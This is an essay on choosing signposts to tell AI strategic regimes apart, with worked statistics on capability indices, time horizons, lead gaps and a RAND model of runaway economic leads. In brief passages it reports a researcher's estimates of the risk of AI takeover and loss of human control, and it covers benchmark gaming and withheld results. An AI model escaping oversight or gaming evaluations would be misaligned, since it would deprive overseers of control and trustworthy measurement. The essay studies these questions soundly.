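# Signposts for telling which AI strategic regime the world is in

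## What signposts are and which AI futures they must tell apart

A signpost is an observable indicator, chosen in advance, whose movement shows that an assumption behind a plan is failing or that another plan now fits better. Researchers working for the U.S. Army developed the idea around 1990 for planning in unsettled times. It suits advanced AI because the right strategy depends on three things nobody yet knows: how far ahead the leading developer or country is (its lead), how quickly AI will go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it (takeoff speed), and whether a given advance in AI helps attackers more than defenders (the offense–defense balance). A strategic regime is a combination of the three that favors one kind of strategy over others. A government that prepares for the wrong regime can do harm, for instance by racing when it should be negotiating, so it needs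 signposts that distinguish the regimes while there is still time to change course.

Officials are uncertain too. Drawing on interviews with senior national security leaders, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report "deep technical uncertainty" as a central theme in a paper for the AI company OpenAI. What AI will be like is unclear enough that contradictory pictures of the security landscape are possible.

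### Assumption-Based Planning

In the late 1980s the U.S. Army was trying to plan its doctrine as far as 30 years ahead, in an exercise called Army 21. Its planners extended current trends into a likely future, which is reasonable when the world changes slowly. Then the Soviet bloc collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), from RAND, a nonprofit research institution that advises the Army, starts instead with something planners can know, the assumptions on which their present plan rests. Planners then watch for the assumptions that might fail. The method is for improving an existing plan rather than writing a new one.

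Assumption-Based Planning has five steps, and the first is to list the plan's assumptions. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies what an organization does or plans to do. They call it important only if its failure would force significant changes. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces and had spent heavily to prepare for that, but the assumption was unimportant in this narrower sense because the plan would have survived fighting alone. The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would work was important, because the plan was in serious trouble if they didn't. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which shares the report's title, replaced "important" with the better term "load-bearing".

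Load-bearing assumptions are easy to miss. The RAND team read the Army's draft doctrine, interviewed its writers and identified 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the examples the team printed, only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing.

The next step is to find the vulnerable assumptions, which are those that some plausible event within the period the plan covers would break. For Army 21, the team asked 16 people at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and had to guess what the Army now did. Before guessing, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The questions were the useful output because they showed which changes the experts thought would matter, such as whether the United Nations could now enforce sanctions or whether new technology had displaced projectile weapons. Dewar and colleagues insist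 on asking what could happen, not what will. They note that the disappearance of the threat in Europe had once seemed unlikely enough to strike from a list.

The other three steps deal with the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and planners can take them in any order. Planners define signposts, which warn that an assumption is weakening; shaping actions, which are meant to make the assumption come out the way they want; and hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case the assumption fails. Dewar's book illustrates these steps with a dinner date. Someone plans a first date on a restaurant patio for Friday, and the plan depends on the guest coming and the weather being good. A "no" to the invitation is a signpost, and so is a forecast of rain that morning. Phoning ahead for a patio table is a shaping action, and so is taking the car to the repair shop if it has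 been acting up. Asking a neighbor in advance to lend a car is a hedging action.

Dewar and colleagues want a signpost's indication to be unambiguous and genuine, and they found the first condition harder to meet. In one of their Army 21 futures, the United Nations takes over from the United States as the world's policeman. A single U.N. intervention would not prove that this was happening, and neither, they argue, would interventions in three of the next four conflicts. No single incident that they could think of would settle it. Technological signposts were clearer. A demonstration of a weapon that defeats long-range missiles is visible, and the usual interval between demonstration and deployment gives a rough idea of when the assumption it threatens will fail. Even so, anti-tank weapons came as a surprise in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, so the team advised some hedging without waiting for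 a signpost.

Dewar and colleagues' most striking case is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to take gas from the Troll field off Norway. The plan depended on gas prices holding. European governments had an informal understanding that kept the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets below 35 percent, but if East and West made peace, cheap Soviet gas would flood in. Shell's planners wrote a scenario for this, "The Greening of Russia", and worked out who might lead such a thaw, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Agenbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Agenbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The appointment was public and came well before the 35 percent limit gave way, which is decent evidence that a signpost can give early warning. The story, taken from a book by Peter Schwartz, doesn't include what Shell did when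 the sign appeared, so it is poor evidence that anybody used the warning.

There is similarly little evidence that the method as a whole works. Dewar and colleagues concede that no planning method can be proven in the short term, so they rely on whether planners find it useful. Dewar's book adds anecdotes from his own practice. In 1987 his team noticed that proposed Army doctrine assumed, without saying so, that America would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The Army rewrote the doctrine to say that the lead mattered and needed to be maintained. Many plans for AI also assume a continuing lead without saying so.

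Assumption-Based Planning is rather loose about which reading of a signpost should set off which action. Dynamic Adaptive Planning, which W. E. Walker and colleagues developed from 2001 onward, is more specific. According to Uncertain Futures, an online guide to such methods, planners choose variables to monitor, called signposts, and set threshold values for them, called triggers, at which they consider new action. They also prepare the responses beforehand, including the money and legal powers. A response may defend the plan without altering it, correct it, exploit an unexpected opportunity, or reopen the whole analysis because its assumptions no longer hold. Suppose a government's AI plan assumes a year's lead over its rival. It might decide now that a gap of nine months means stricter enforcement of export controls and a gap of three months means abandoning the plan. For AI, the word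 "trigger" is best kept for cases where a named actor has said it will take a named action at a given value. Most numbers quoted about AI progress have no such commitment attached.

### Three unknowns, and the strategies they favor

Neither a company's lead nor takeoff speed means much without the other. If AI needs three years to go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them, a company with a six-month lead has a modest head start, and its rivals will reach each stage soon after it does. If the same progress takes four months, the company finishes before its nearest rival begins. The offense–defense balance then determines how much damage a rival or a criminal can do with the capabilities the leader had six months earlier.

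A lead longer than the takeoff gives the leader more reason to act decisively if attackers have the advantage. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the *Situational Awareness* series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes this case forcefully. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. He also thinks every month of lead makes development safer, since developers in a tight race abandon caution. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends a related policy in a paper on two scenarios for 2028. It argues that democracies have the advantage and should mainly avoid squandering it by helping China catch up.

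*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* makes the opposing case that technical capability seldom turns cleanly into strategic advantage, because systems that excel in controlled settings often fail against an adversary who is trying to break them, and a present advantage is little assurance of a future one. The strength of this objection depends on takeoff speed, because adversaries need time to find countermeasures. A slow takeoff gives them that time, but a very fast one might not.

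When takeoff is fast and the leader is only a few weeks ahead, it cannot pause to check whether its systems are safe, because its rival would pass it. The rival is in the same position. Each would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can do so alone, so this regime favors a negotiated slowdown. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's report on AI governance examines what each of four possible scenarios would need to end well. They prefer "Off Switch and Halt". *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests they prefer it because it depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in more than one way. Those conditions are still demanding, because rival states must agree and be able to check on each other.

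Broad resilience, meaning better defenses everywhere and for everyone, is the natural plan when leads are short and the takeoff is slow. Many actors will then have similar systems, so no one can dominate and a halt is less urgent. The offense–defense balance determines how hard resilience will be to achieve. Wide release strengthens everybody if defenders gain more than attackers from each new model, but makes resilience harder if attackers gain more. The Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning*, a commentary from spring 2026, discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that reportedly finds and exploits thousands of unknown software flaws. It treats the model as a glimpse of a balance tilting toward whoever exploits AI first. That claim depends on the size of the lead as well as on the strength of offense, and the same commentary cites a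 U.S. official as saying that OpenAI and Google were not far behind. If the official is right, the advantage of being first would have been brief.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, sorts possible AI futures by how much political will there is to address the risk that AI systems escape human control. His Plan D is close to the present world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan C, a leading company is willing to use much of its lead for safety, and in Plan B, the U.S. government treats gaining time for its companies as a national priority. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, Greenblatt tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and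 about 7 percent under Plan A. These are one researcher's judgments, and the precise figures deserve little weight. The distinctions between the plans are more useful, because a lead reduces risk only if whoever holds it is willing to use the time. Greenblatt's scheme therefore requires signposts that measure this willingness as well as the gap between companies.

### Eight worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most explicit attempt to turn this uncertainty into a planning tool. Jake Sullivan, U.S. National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who previously built AI systems for the U.S. government, wrote the essay for *Foreign Affairs* (published January 27, 2026, according to UDLAP Observatorio Global, a university observatory in Mexico). They think every confident argument about AI policy rests on hidden assumptions,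 and they use three yes-or-no questions to expose them.

Three questions, each with two possible answers, define eight worlds. The first is whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence, defined here to include the ability to improve itself, or stay "bounded and jagged", impressive in some fields, weak in others and eventually stuck for a while. The second is whether rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly, through theft, leaked models or distillation (training a weaker system to imitate a stronger one), or whether the frontier depends on hardware, data and expertise that are hard to reproduce. The third is whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on adoption and cheap imitation.

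| World | AI's course | Catching up | China | What Sullivan and Feldman suggest for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Possibly a new Manhattan Project, with the strictest export controls; explore mutual restraint |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Guard a sole lead, pace development for safety, share access selectively |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and harden cyber, biological and physical infrastructure |
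| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Either hold back, or use a brief lead to build defenses |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Long-term industrial policy and fast adoption at home and abroad |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety, accountability and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Compete to spread American systems; open or license safe versions |
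| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as with 5G networks |

Knowing which row of the table describes the world still leaves much of the strategy undecided. Decisive action, negotiated restraint and resilience all appear in the superintelligence half, sometimes in the same row. In World 1, Sullivan and Feldman consider both a crash program and an agreement with Beijing. They admit that the agreement would be fragile because of mistrust, the difficulty of verification and the gains from cheating. If the United States reached superintelligence first, it would also have to decide whether to stop others from following.

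The essay recommends that a government take the world it thinks most likely as a base case, test each policy against it, and hedge against the worst of the others by favoring policies that work in several worlds or that it can reverse. The government should also keep a plan ready for each of the eight worlds. The National Security Council would use the matrix to stress-test policy, while the intelligence community would track movement along the three axes and update the odds of each world. The essay lists three things to track, which are signposts although it doesn't call them that: the pace of progress at the frontier, how fast others replicate new capabilities, and shifts in Chinese investment. It has no triggers, however, because it gives no values for these signposts and no action that would follow from a particular reading. It says only that senior officials should be "prepared to recommend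 policy adjustments" when another world starts to look more likely.

A further difficulty, which Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge, is that policy changes where the world falls on the axes. Export controls make catching up harder, and Beijing's decision to race depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is moving. Sullivan and Feldman expect that in World 2 China would start racing more or less overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. An analyst watching Chinese investment would then see the change only after the event that mattered most. In the years before, the analyst would have been right that China was not racing but too reassured by it.

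Sullivan and Feldman's axes also differ from the three unknowns. Superintelligence or bounded AI corresponds roughly to takeoff speed, ease of catching up determines how long a lead lasts, and China's behavior concerns a rival's intentions. The offense–defense balance is not an axis, although it comes up in particular worlds, as in the call to harden infrastructure in World 3. Its omission matters most in World 7, where they suggest that Washington might publish or widely license safe versions of key systems. That is sensible if AI helps defenders more than attackers. If it helps attackers more, the policy depends on those versions staying safe, and anyone who can download a model's trained parameters can try to remove its safeguards. The right policy can therefore differ between governments that agree they are in World 7.

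The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, asked foreign policy experts which of four worlds 2035 would fall into. The worlds differ in AI capability and in the governance structures around it. Every such scheme includes capability, so most signposts begin with some measure of it.

### Two yardsticks for AI progress

Two measures of capability recur in almost every discussion of AI signposts. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, go out of date quickly: an old one is too easy for new models and a new one too hard for old models. Epoch gets around this with a statistical technique from educational testing. It assumes that each model has one underlying capability, C, and each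 benchmark a difficulty, D, and that the model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is a number for how sharply that benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. Epoch fits all the C, D and a values together to the published scores, so it can compare two models that took largely different tests, provided that other models link the tests.

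An ECI score has no natural zero or unit, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a model at 150 is not twice as capable as one at 75. Converting a difference into months requires knowing how many points the frontier gains in a year, and that rate changes. Two models can have the same ECI even if one is much better at mathematics and the other at writing software. The score leaves out skills that no benchmark tests, and a model trained heavily on material resembling the tests will score higher than it should. Epoch can score only models that it or others have been able to test, so a model that a company uses privately has no score until someone outside gets access.

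METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in 2025. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and either times skilled people doing them or estimates how long they would take. It then has an AI model attempt each task several times and fits a curve of success against task length. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 percent horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one.

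A time horizon of four hours means that a model has even odds of completing tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The model itself may finish in ten minutes or run for much longer. A model with this horizon can't necessarily replace half a day of somebody's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly scored by a program, whereas real work involves knowing a particular company's code, guessing what a colleague meant and producing something other people will accept. The model also fails half of its attempts at tasks of this length, which is tolerable only if the results are easy to check.

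The curve also becomes unreliable when the suite has too few tasks that strong models still fail, and long tasks are expensive to build and to time with human workers. Once a model succeeds at nearly everything in the suite, the suite gives only a lower bound on its horizon, with a very wide margin of error. This weakens the curve as a signpost of takeoff speed, because it is least reliable for the strongest models, which a government would most want to measure.

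## What makes a signpost early and reliable enough to act on

A signpost has to be both timely and reliable, and improving one often worsens the other. METR's time horizon is least precise for the strongest models, but an imprecise reading can still be useful if it comes early, since even a precise one is useless once it is too late to act.

### Timeliness

A signpost is timely if

detection time + decision time + time for the action to work < window

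The window for acting lasts from when the change begins until the action can no longer help. Detection time includes collecting the data, publishing them and waiting until there are enough to tell a trend from a blip.

Suppose a government expects a rival to reach a dangerous capability 12 months after the rival's progress starts to accelerate, and plans to respond by cutting off the rival's supply of advanced chips. Progress figures come out every three months, a month late, so the government might need four months to notice the acceleration. Ministers need three more months to agree on the cutoff. The rival already has a stock of chips, so the cutoff takes another nine months to slow it down. These delays add up to 16 months, so the cutoff would start to slow the rival four months too late.

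Warning time is the time between a signpost's first usable reading and the last moment when acting on it would still help. Here it is negative, because the cutoff has to begin by month three and the first usable reading arrives in month four. Agreeing on the response in advance would save ministers at most three months, which still leaves a total of 13 months. The government needs an earlier signpost or a faster action. A measure that worked in three months, such as shutting the rival out of rented data centers, would raise warning time to five months and give ministers time to debate.

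Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, apply the same reasoning to the Delta Programme, the Netherlands' national plan for flood protection and fresh water. They take the date when a defense will no longer be adequate and subtract the time needed to study, prepare and build what comes next. The result is the latest date for a decision, and the signpost has to change before then. A large flood defense can take 20 to 30 years, so its signpost has to change decades before the flooding becomes intolerable. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that waiting for a signal is sometimes too risky and a government has to decide without one. AI policy probably includes such cases, because a government can't recruit and train a corps of inspectors in the weeks after an alarm.

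Acting too early is also a mistake. A government that halts its own AI companies at the first hint of a fast takeoff may lose the lead it had hoped to use for safety work. *Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* defines "on time" as early enough to prevent avoidable damage but not so early that the action brings unnecessary costs. It also recommends testing whether a plan can adapt on time before the plan is put into effect.

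### Reliability

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that takeoff will be fast, and has an indicator that fires in 80 percent of fast worlds and 20 percent of slow ones. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 300 are fast, and the indicator fires in 240 of them. The other 700 are slow, and it fires in 140. The indicator therefore fires in 380 worlds, of which 240 are fast. If it fires, the probability of a fast takeoff rises to 63 percent, but the chance of a false alarm is still more than one in three.

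The general rule uses odds rather than probabilities:

odds after the reading = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 30 percent, and an indicator has an 80 percent chance of appearing in a fast takeoff and a 20 percent chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable the indicator is in one regime than in the other, here 80/20, or 4. If the indicator appears, the analyst's odds of a fast takeoff go from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 63 percent. If it does not appear, the ratio is 20/80, and the probability falls to about 10 percent.

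If a second indicator of the same quality also fires, the probability rises to 87 percent, provided that the two are independent. Independent here means that among both fast worlds and slow ones, the first firing doesn't make the second more likely to fire. A second indicator that always repeats the first adds nothing, since it fires in the same 380 worlds and leaves the probability at 63 percent. Many real pairs fall in between, probably including capability scores that draw on overlapping benchmarks. If the second indicator copies the first half the time and gives an independent reading otherwise, the probability rises only to 72 percent.

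Haasnoot and colleagues advise planners to correct for correlation between signposts to avoid overconfidence. Institutions find this hard. In *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, Popper (2022) observes that people can game a decision by adding redundant data and modeling runs until nobody hears the other views. He also cites Herbert Simon's idea of "uncertainty absorption", in which the staff who gather intelligence know how shaky some of it is but pass summaries up the organization that leave out the doubts. A minister may be told that five indicators agree without being told that all five come from the same set of tests.

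Nobody has a record of past fast and slow takeoffs from which to count the 80 percent and the 20 percent, so analysts have to estimate them from models or by judgment. If the true ratio between them could be anything from 2 to 8, then after the signpost fires once, the probability could be anywhere from 46 to 77 percent.

The probability needed to justify acting depends on how much harm each possible error would do. If acting needlessly and failing to act are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent and a single firing is enough. If acting needlessly does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90 percent, and even two independent firings fall slightly short. If failing to act does twenty times as much harm, the threshold is about 5 percent. The analyst should then act immediately, because the probability would still be 10 percent even if the indicator didn't fire, so the indicator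 isn't worth building, at least for this decision.

### Early signals and convincing ones

Flood planners have thought about monitoring for longer than AI strategists have, and they have had to detect slow trends in noisy data. Haasnoot and colleagues ask whether a signpost is measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and connected to the institutions that would have to respond. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) proposes the criteria of relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. Completeness and parsimony make most sense as tests of a whole set of signposts, which should cover the changes that matter without indicators that add nothing.

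Signposts that give early warning are often less convincing to the officials who must act on them. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts that track an outside force, such as global sea level, from those that track how well a country is coping, such as flood damage. The outside force is closer to the source of the change and usually shows a trend sooner. Flood damage also depends on many other things, including where people build houses, and the worst floods are too rare to reveal a trend. But officials care about damage and will act on it. In AI, the speed of research inside a company is a leading indicator. AI's effect on national income is a trailing indicator, but a finance ministry will find it more persuasive.

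Because disasters are rare, planners can track something more common that is correlated with them. The Dutch planners use average summer river flow as a stand-in for extreme flows. Coastal planners can count small floods to anticipate large ones, although a threshold that almost guarantees a timely warning may trigger it decades too early.

To find out how early their signposts would move, Haasnoot and colleagues generated many artificial weather records, some for the present climate and some for a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100, and checked when a statistical test would detect the difference. For the summer rainfall deficit, the test detected a trend in half of the warming records at some point between about 2025 and 2035. Average summer river flow took about ten years longer, until 2035 to 2045, so the choice of indicator affected how early the warning came.

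The test used a 5 percent significance level, so an unchanged climate would set it off 5 percent of the time. A looser level gives earlier signals but more false alarms. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calling a signal strong if its significance level is below 5 percent, moderate from 5 to 15 percent and weak up to 25 percent. Weak signals are enough to justify research and preparation, while large investments usually need strong ones. This is sensible advice for AI too, since little is lost by drafting a law or opening a channel to a rival government if the alarm is false.

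However, they wrongly take the 5 percent to mean a 95 percent probability that the climate has changed, when it only describes how often an unchanged climate produces the signal. The probability of change also depends on the prior and on how often a changed climate produces the signal. If a changed climate does so half the time, the likelihood ratio is 50/5, or 10, and a 30 percent prior rises to 81 percent. A weak signal at the 25 percent level can never have a ratio above 4, however sensitive the test. Repeating the test every year makes false alarms more likely, so the real ratios are lower.

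Haasnoot and colleagues described the Dutch system the year before the programme was due to apply it, so the evidence for it comes from simulation and from the experience of designing it. Some of the officials involved doubted they needed it, since they already reviewed their plans every six years. The programme hadn't set numerical triggers and treated any detected trend as a signal. When early signs suggested that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, the programme commissioned more research but didn't change its building schedule.

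### When a lead feeds itself

The Dutch planners could compare a warming climate with an unchanged one because climate science gave them a model of both. AI strategy has no model as well founded. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, attempts to model when a temporary lead in AI turns into lasting economic dominance. In the model, a leading bloc and a following bloc each produce a single good using capital, human workers and AI that can do any job a worker can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if the gap between them keeps widening on its own until no policy open to the follower can close it in time to matter.

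Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so zero means parity and equal steps mean equal multiples. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how productive each bloc's technology makes its labor, whether human or AI. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how widely each economy uses AI, and the hardware gap, h, is the difference in computing capacity. If investment responds quickly, the income gap y is simply x + z. If it responds slowly, a capital gap enters as well and delays the effect on income. Each year the gaps change as follows:

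change in x = φ + λx·x + β·z

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − penalty if z is larger than h

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, which lasts for a set period and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks if left alone. A negative value means the gap closes because followers copy and catch up; at −0.14 it halves in five years. β is learning by doing, or how much running AI widely improves it. ρ is how strongly better technology encourages wider use, and μ is how much of a higher income goes into hardware. When hardware is scarce, h replaces z in the first line, because a bloc can't learn from systems it lacks the computers to run.

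What happens after the head start fades depends only on the other coefficients. If λx is positive, the technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, in which the leader uses its better AI to build still better AI. A lead can also grow when λx and λz are both negative, because technology and deployment reinforce each other. With plentiful hardware, this happens if

β·ρ > λx·λz

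A lead grows when βρ, the strength of the loop from deployment to better technology and back, exceeds the product of the two λs, which measures the strength of the forces that close the gaps. In an illustrative case called "scaling wall", β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25, so the loop's strength is 0.005 against 0.0625 and every lead fades. In the "development flywheel", β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are −0.2, so the loop's strength is 0.81 against 0.04 and even a tiny lead grows.

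A hardware shortage slows the cycle in which income pays for data centers, data centers allow wider deployment, and wider deployment improves the technology and raises income again. But the shortage can also entrench the leader, whose higher income pays for more data centers.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most coefficients at random from wide ranges and giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Between 20.0 and 23.6 percent of runs converged at each head start, but a longer head start made divergence more severe. Where investment responded quickly, the income gap reached a hundredfold in 45.8 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62.0 percent of runs with a 24-month one. At that gap, if the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of the leader's spending.

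The length of a lead is therefore a poor guide to which regime the world is in. The sign of the overall feedback identifies the regime, because gaps shrink by themselves if it is negative and grow if it is positive. But this conclusion comes more from the model's design than from the simulations. Sytsma classifies a run as convergent by its feedback coefficients, which don't include the head start, so changing the head start's length could alter the share of convergent runs only by chance. The model also assumes that feedback is equally strong at every size of gap. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, some runaway gaps would settle at a large but finite size. The size of a lead would then matter more.

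The size of the gap between leader and follower is also uninformative early on. Sytsma's illustrative cases all had the same head start and followed identical paths until it ended, so a gap measured during that period is equally likely in every regime (a likelihood ratio of 1). The gap can mislead even much later. In the divergent runs that didn't reach a hundredfold gap, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

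The simulations also test whether a response to a signpost would work. Once the leader's income reaches five times the follower's, the follower adopts one of two policies. Full-stack denial combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. Here the follower imposes the chip controls, although discussions of them usually assume the leader does. Ecosystem containment uses standards, procurement rules and restrictions on platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years, among runs that would otherwise have reached one.

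| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

A fivefold income gap gives ample warning in a regime where the gap grows slowly and almost none in one where it grows quickly. If the logarithm of the gap grows at a continuous rate of 0.1 a year, the gap takes more than ten years to go from fivefold to a hundredfold. At a rate of 0.5, it takes about two. In runs with an intelligence explosion, strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower acted very early, and its success fell quickly with delay. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force,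 which fits these runs better than the runs without an explosion. In those, weak denial succeeded in 30 percent of cases and strong denial in 93 percent, and strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

The contrast between the last two columns also depends on how strong policy can be in the model. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.5, so denial seldom turns a positive feedback negative. A policy that affected more of the leader's research would have done better. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs, because hundredfold gaps were rare without an explosion.

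The percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. Sytsma drew λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, which alone makes it positive in about five runs out of eight, and a narrower range would have given a very different share of runaway leads. The top of the range comes from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, multiplied by two fractions that Sytsma chose for simplicity. The model also makes the strong assumption that AI can replace any worker, and relaxing it weakens the link from deployment to income while humans still do much of the work. It leaves out trade between the blocs and the chance that the leader loses control of its AI. Most importantly, the model measures income, and a bloc with a hundred times the income of a nuclear-armed rival might still be unable to coerce it. Sytsma takes no position on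 how economic dominance becomes political or military power.

In the model, the same lead can fade or grow depending on feedback, so an analyst who watches only the lead will miss the difference. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast deployment is growing, how much income leaders reinvest in hardware and how much their systems improve through use. Sytsma sets no threshold for any of these signposts, so an analyst would still have to decide what level should trigger action.

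### How an indicator decays

Unlike sea level, AI indicators can change because someone is monitoring them. They measure companies and governments, which can find out what will happen when a number crosses a threshold and change their behavior in response. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed in British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

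The worked example shows how this makes an indicator less informative. The original indicator fired in 80 percent of fast worlds and 20 percent of slow ones. Suppose a reading above the threshold now brings regulation, so companies in fast worlds withhold their best results and the indicator fires in only 40 percent of those worlds. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2, and a firing raises the 30 percent prior to 46 percent rather than 63. If the indicator doesn't fire, the probability of a fast takeoff falls only to 24 percent rather than 10.

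Companies can also face pressure to raise their scores. If a high score attracts investors, companies will train their models on material that resembles the test, and the indicator might start to fire in 60 percent of slow worlds. A firing then raises the probability only to 36 percent. A company may face both pressures at once, one from its regulator and one from its investors, and an outsider can't easily tell which is stronger.

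An indicator can become less reliable once decisions depend on it, even if nobody cheats. A team whose budget depends on a number will work on whatever moves the number, so the number gradually becomes a weaker sign of what it used to stand for. The likelihood ratio that analysts estimated before the indicator mattered then overstates the strength of the evidence. A trigger with serious consequences therefore needs a fresh estimate of its ratio after it takes effect, though there may be few events to estimate it from.

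Using several indicators helps if the people behind them have different incentives. A company's report of its own progress and a rival's estimate of it may both be biased, but probably in different directions, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two of the company's own figures. Replacing old tests with new ones also helps, but it removes the baseline needed to see a trend. Keeping a test secret slows its loss of reliability most directly, but it also makes the result harder for outsiders to check, and so less convincing to the officials who would have to act on it.

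## Gaps between frontier developers

People usually state a lead in months, but analysts have to infer it from scores and release dates. They can calculate two gaps from these data. The vertical gap is the difference in score between the leader and a follower on a given date. The horizontal gap is the time since the leader reached the follower's current score. A government that wants to know whether the leader could finish a fast takeoff alone needs the horizontal gap, which it can compare with the takeoff's likely length. The vertical gap is a better guide to what the leader can already do that its rivals can't.

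### Points and months

The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 157.33. The best model at the time was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.48, so the vertical gap was 5.15 points. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI brought out the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate,

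gap in months = 12 × 5.15 / 14 = 4.4

The release dates lead to the same answer. The first model to score higher than Kimi K3 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, 2026, 133 days (4.4 months) before Kimi K3.

The two methods agree here because the frontier was close to its trend line. Often it isn't, because it stands still between releases and then jumps. On June 20, 2024, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, was 4.7 points behind the new leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap similar to Kimi K3's. But Qwen2-72B also scored just below GPT-4, which had come out in March 2023, so the horizontal gap was 15 months. Epoch AI has sometimes counted scores within one point of each other as equal. Under that rule, Qwen2-72B had caught up with GPT-4, so the gap is measured from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus edged past GPT-4, and is under four months. The one-point tolerance shortens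 the gap by 11 months because the frontier had barely moved for a year.

A jump by the leader widens the vertical gap but leaves the horizontal gap unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch scored at 167 in September 2026, took the vertical gap to Kimi K3 from about 5 points to about 10, or eight months at the trend rate. The horizontal gap was six months that day with or without Astra, because it depends only on when the frontier passed Kimi K3's score, in March. Until a follower releases something better, its horizontal gap grows by one day per day however fast the leader is improving, so the measure is poor at detecting a leader that suddenly pulls away. The horizontal gap can fall abruptly, though, when a follower releases a better model. The day before Kimi K3 came out, China's was 7.1 months.

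Both gaps are uncertain because the scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval is 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3 and 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5, so even a five-point gap is only slightly larger than the uncertainty.

### Who has led, and for how long

GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI puts their median time at the top at about seven weeks, and the longest, OpenAI's o1, led for 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes the 17 changes of lead as a sign of much fiercer competition.

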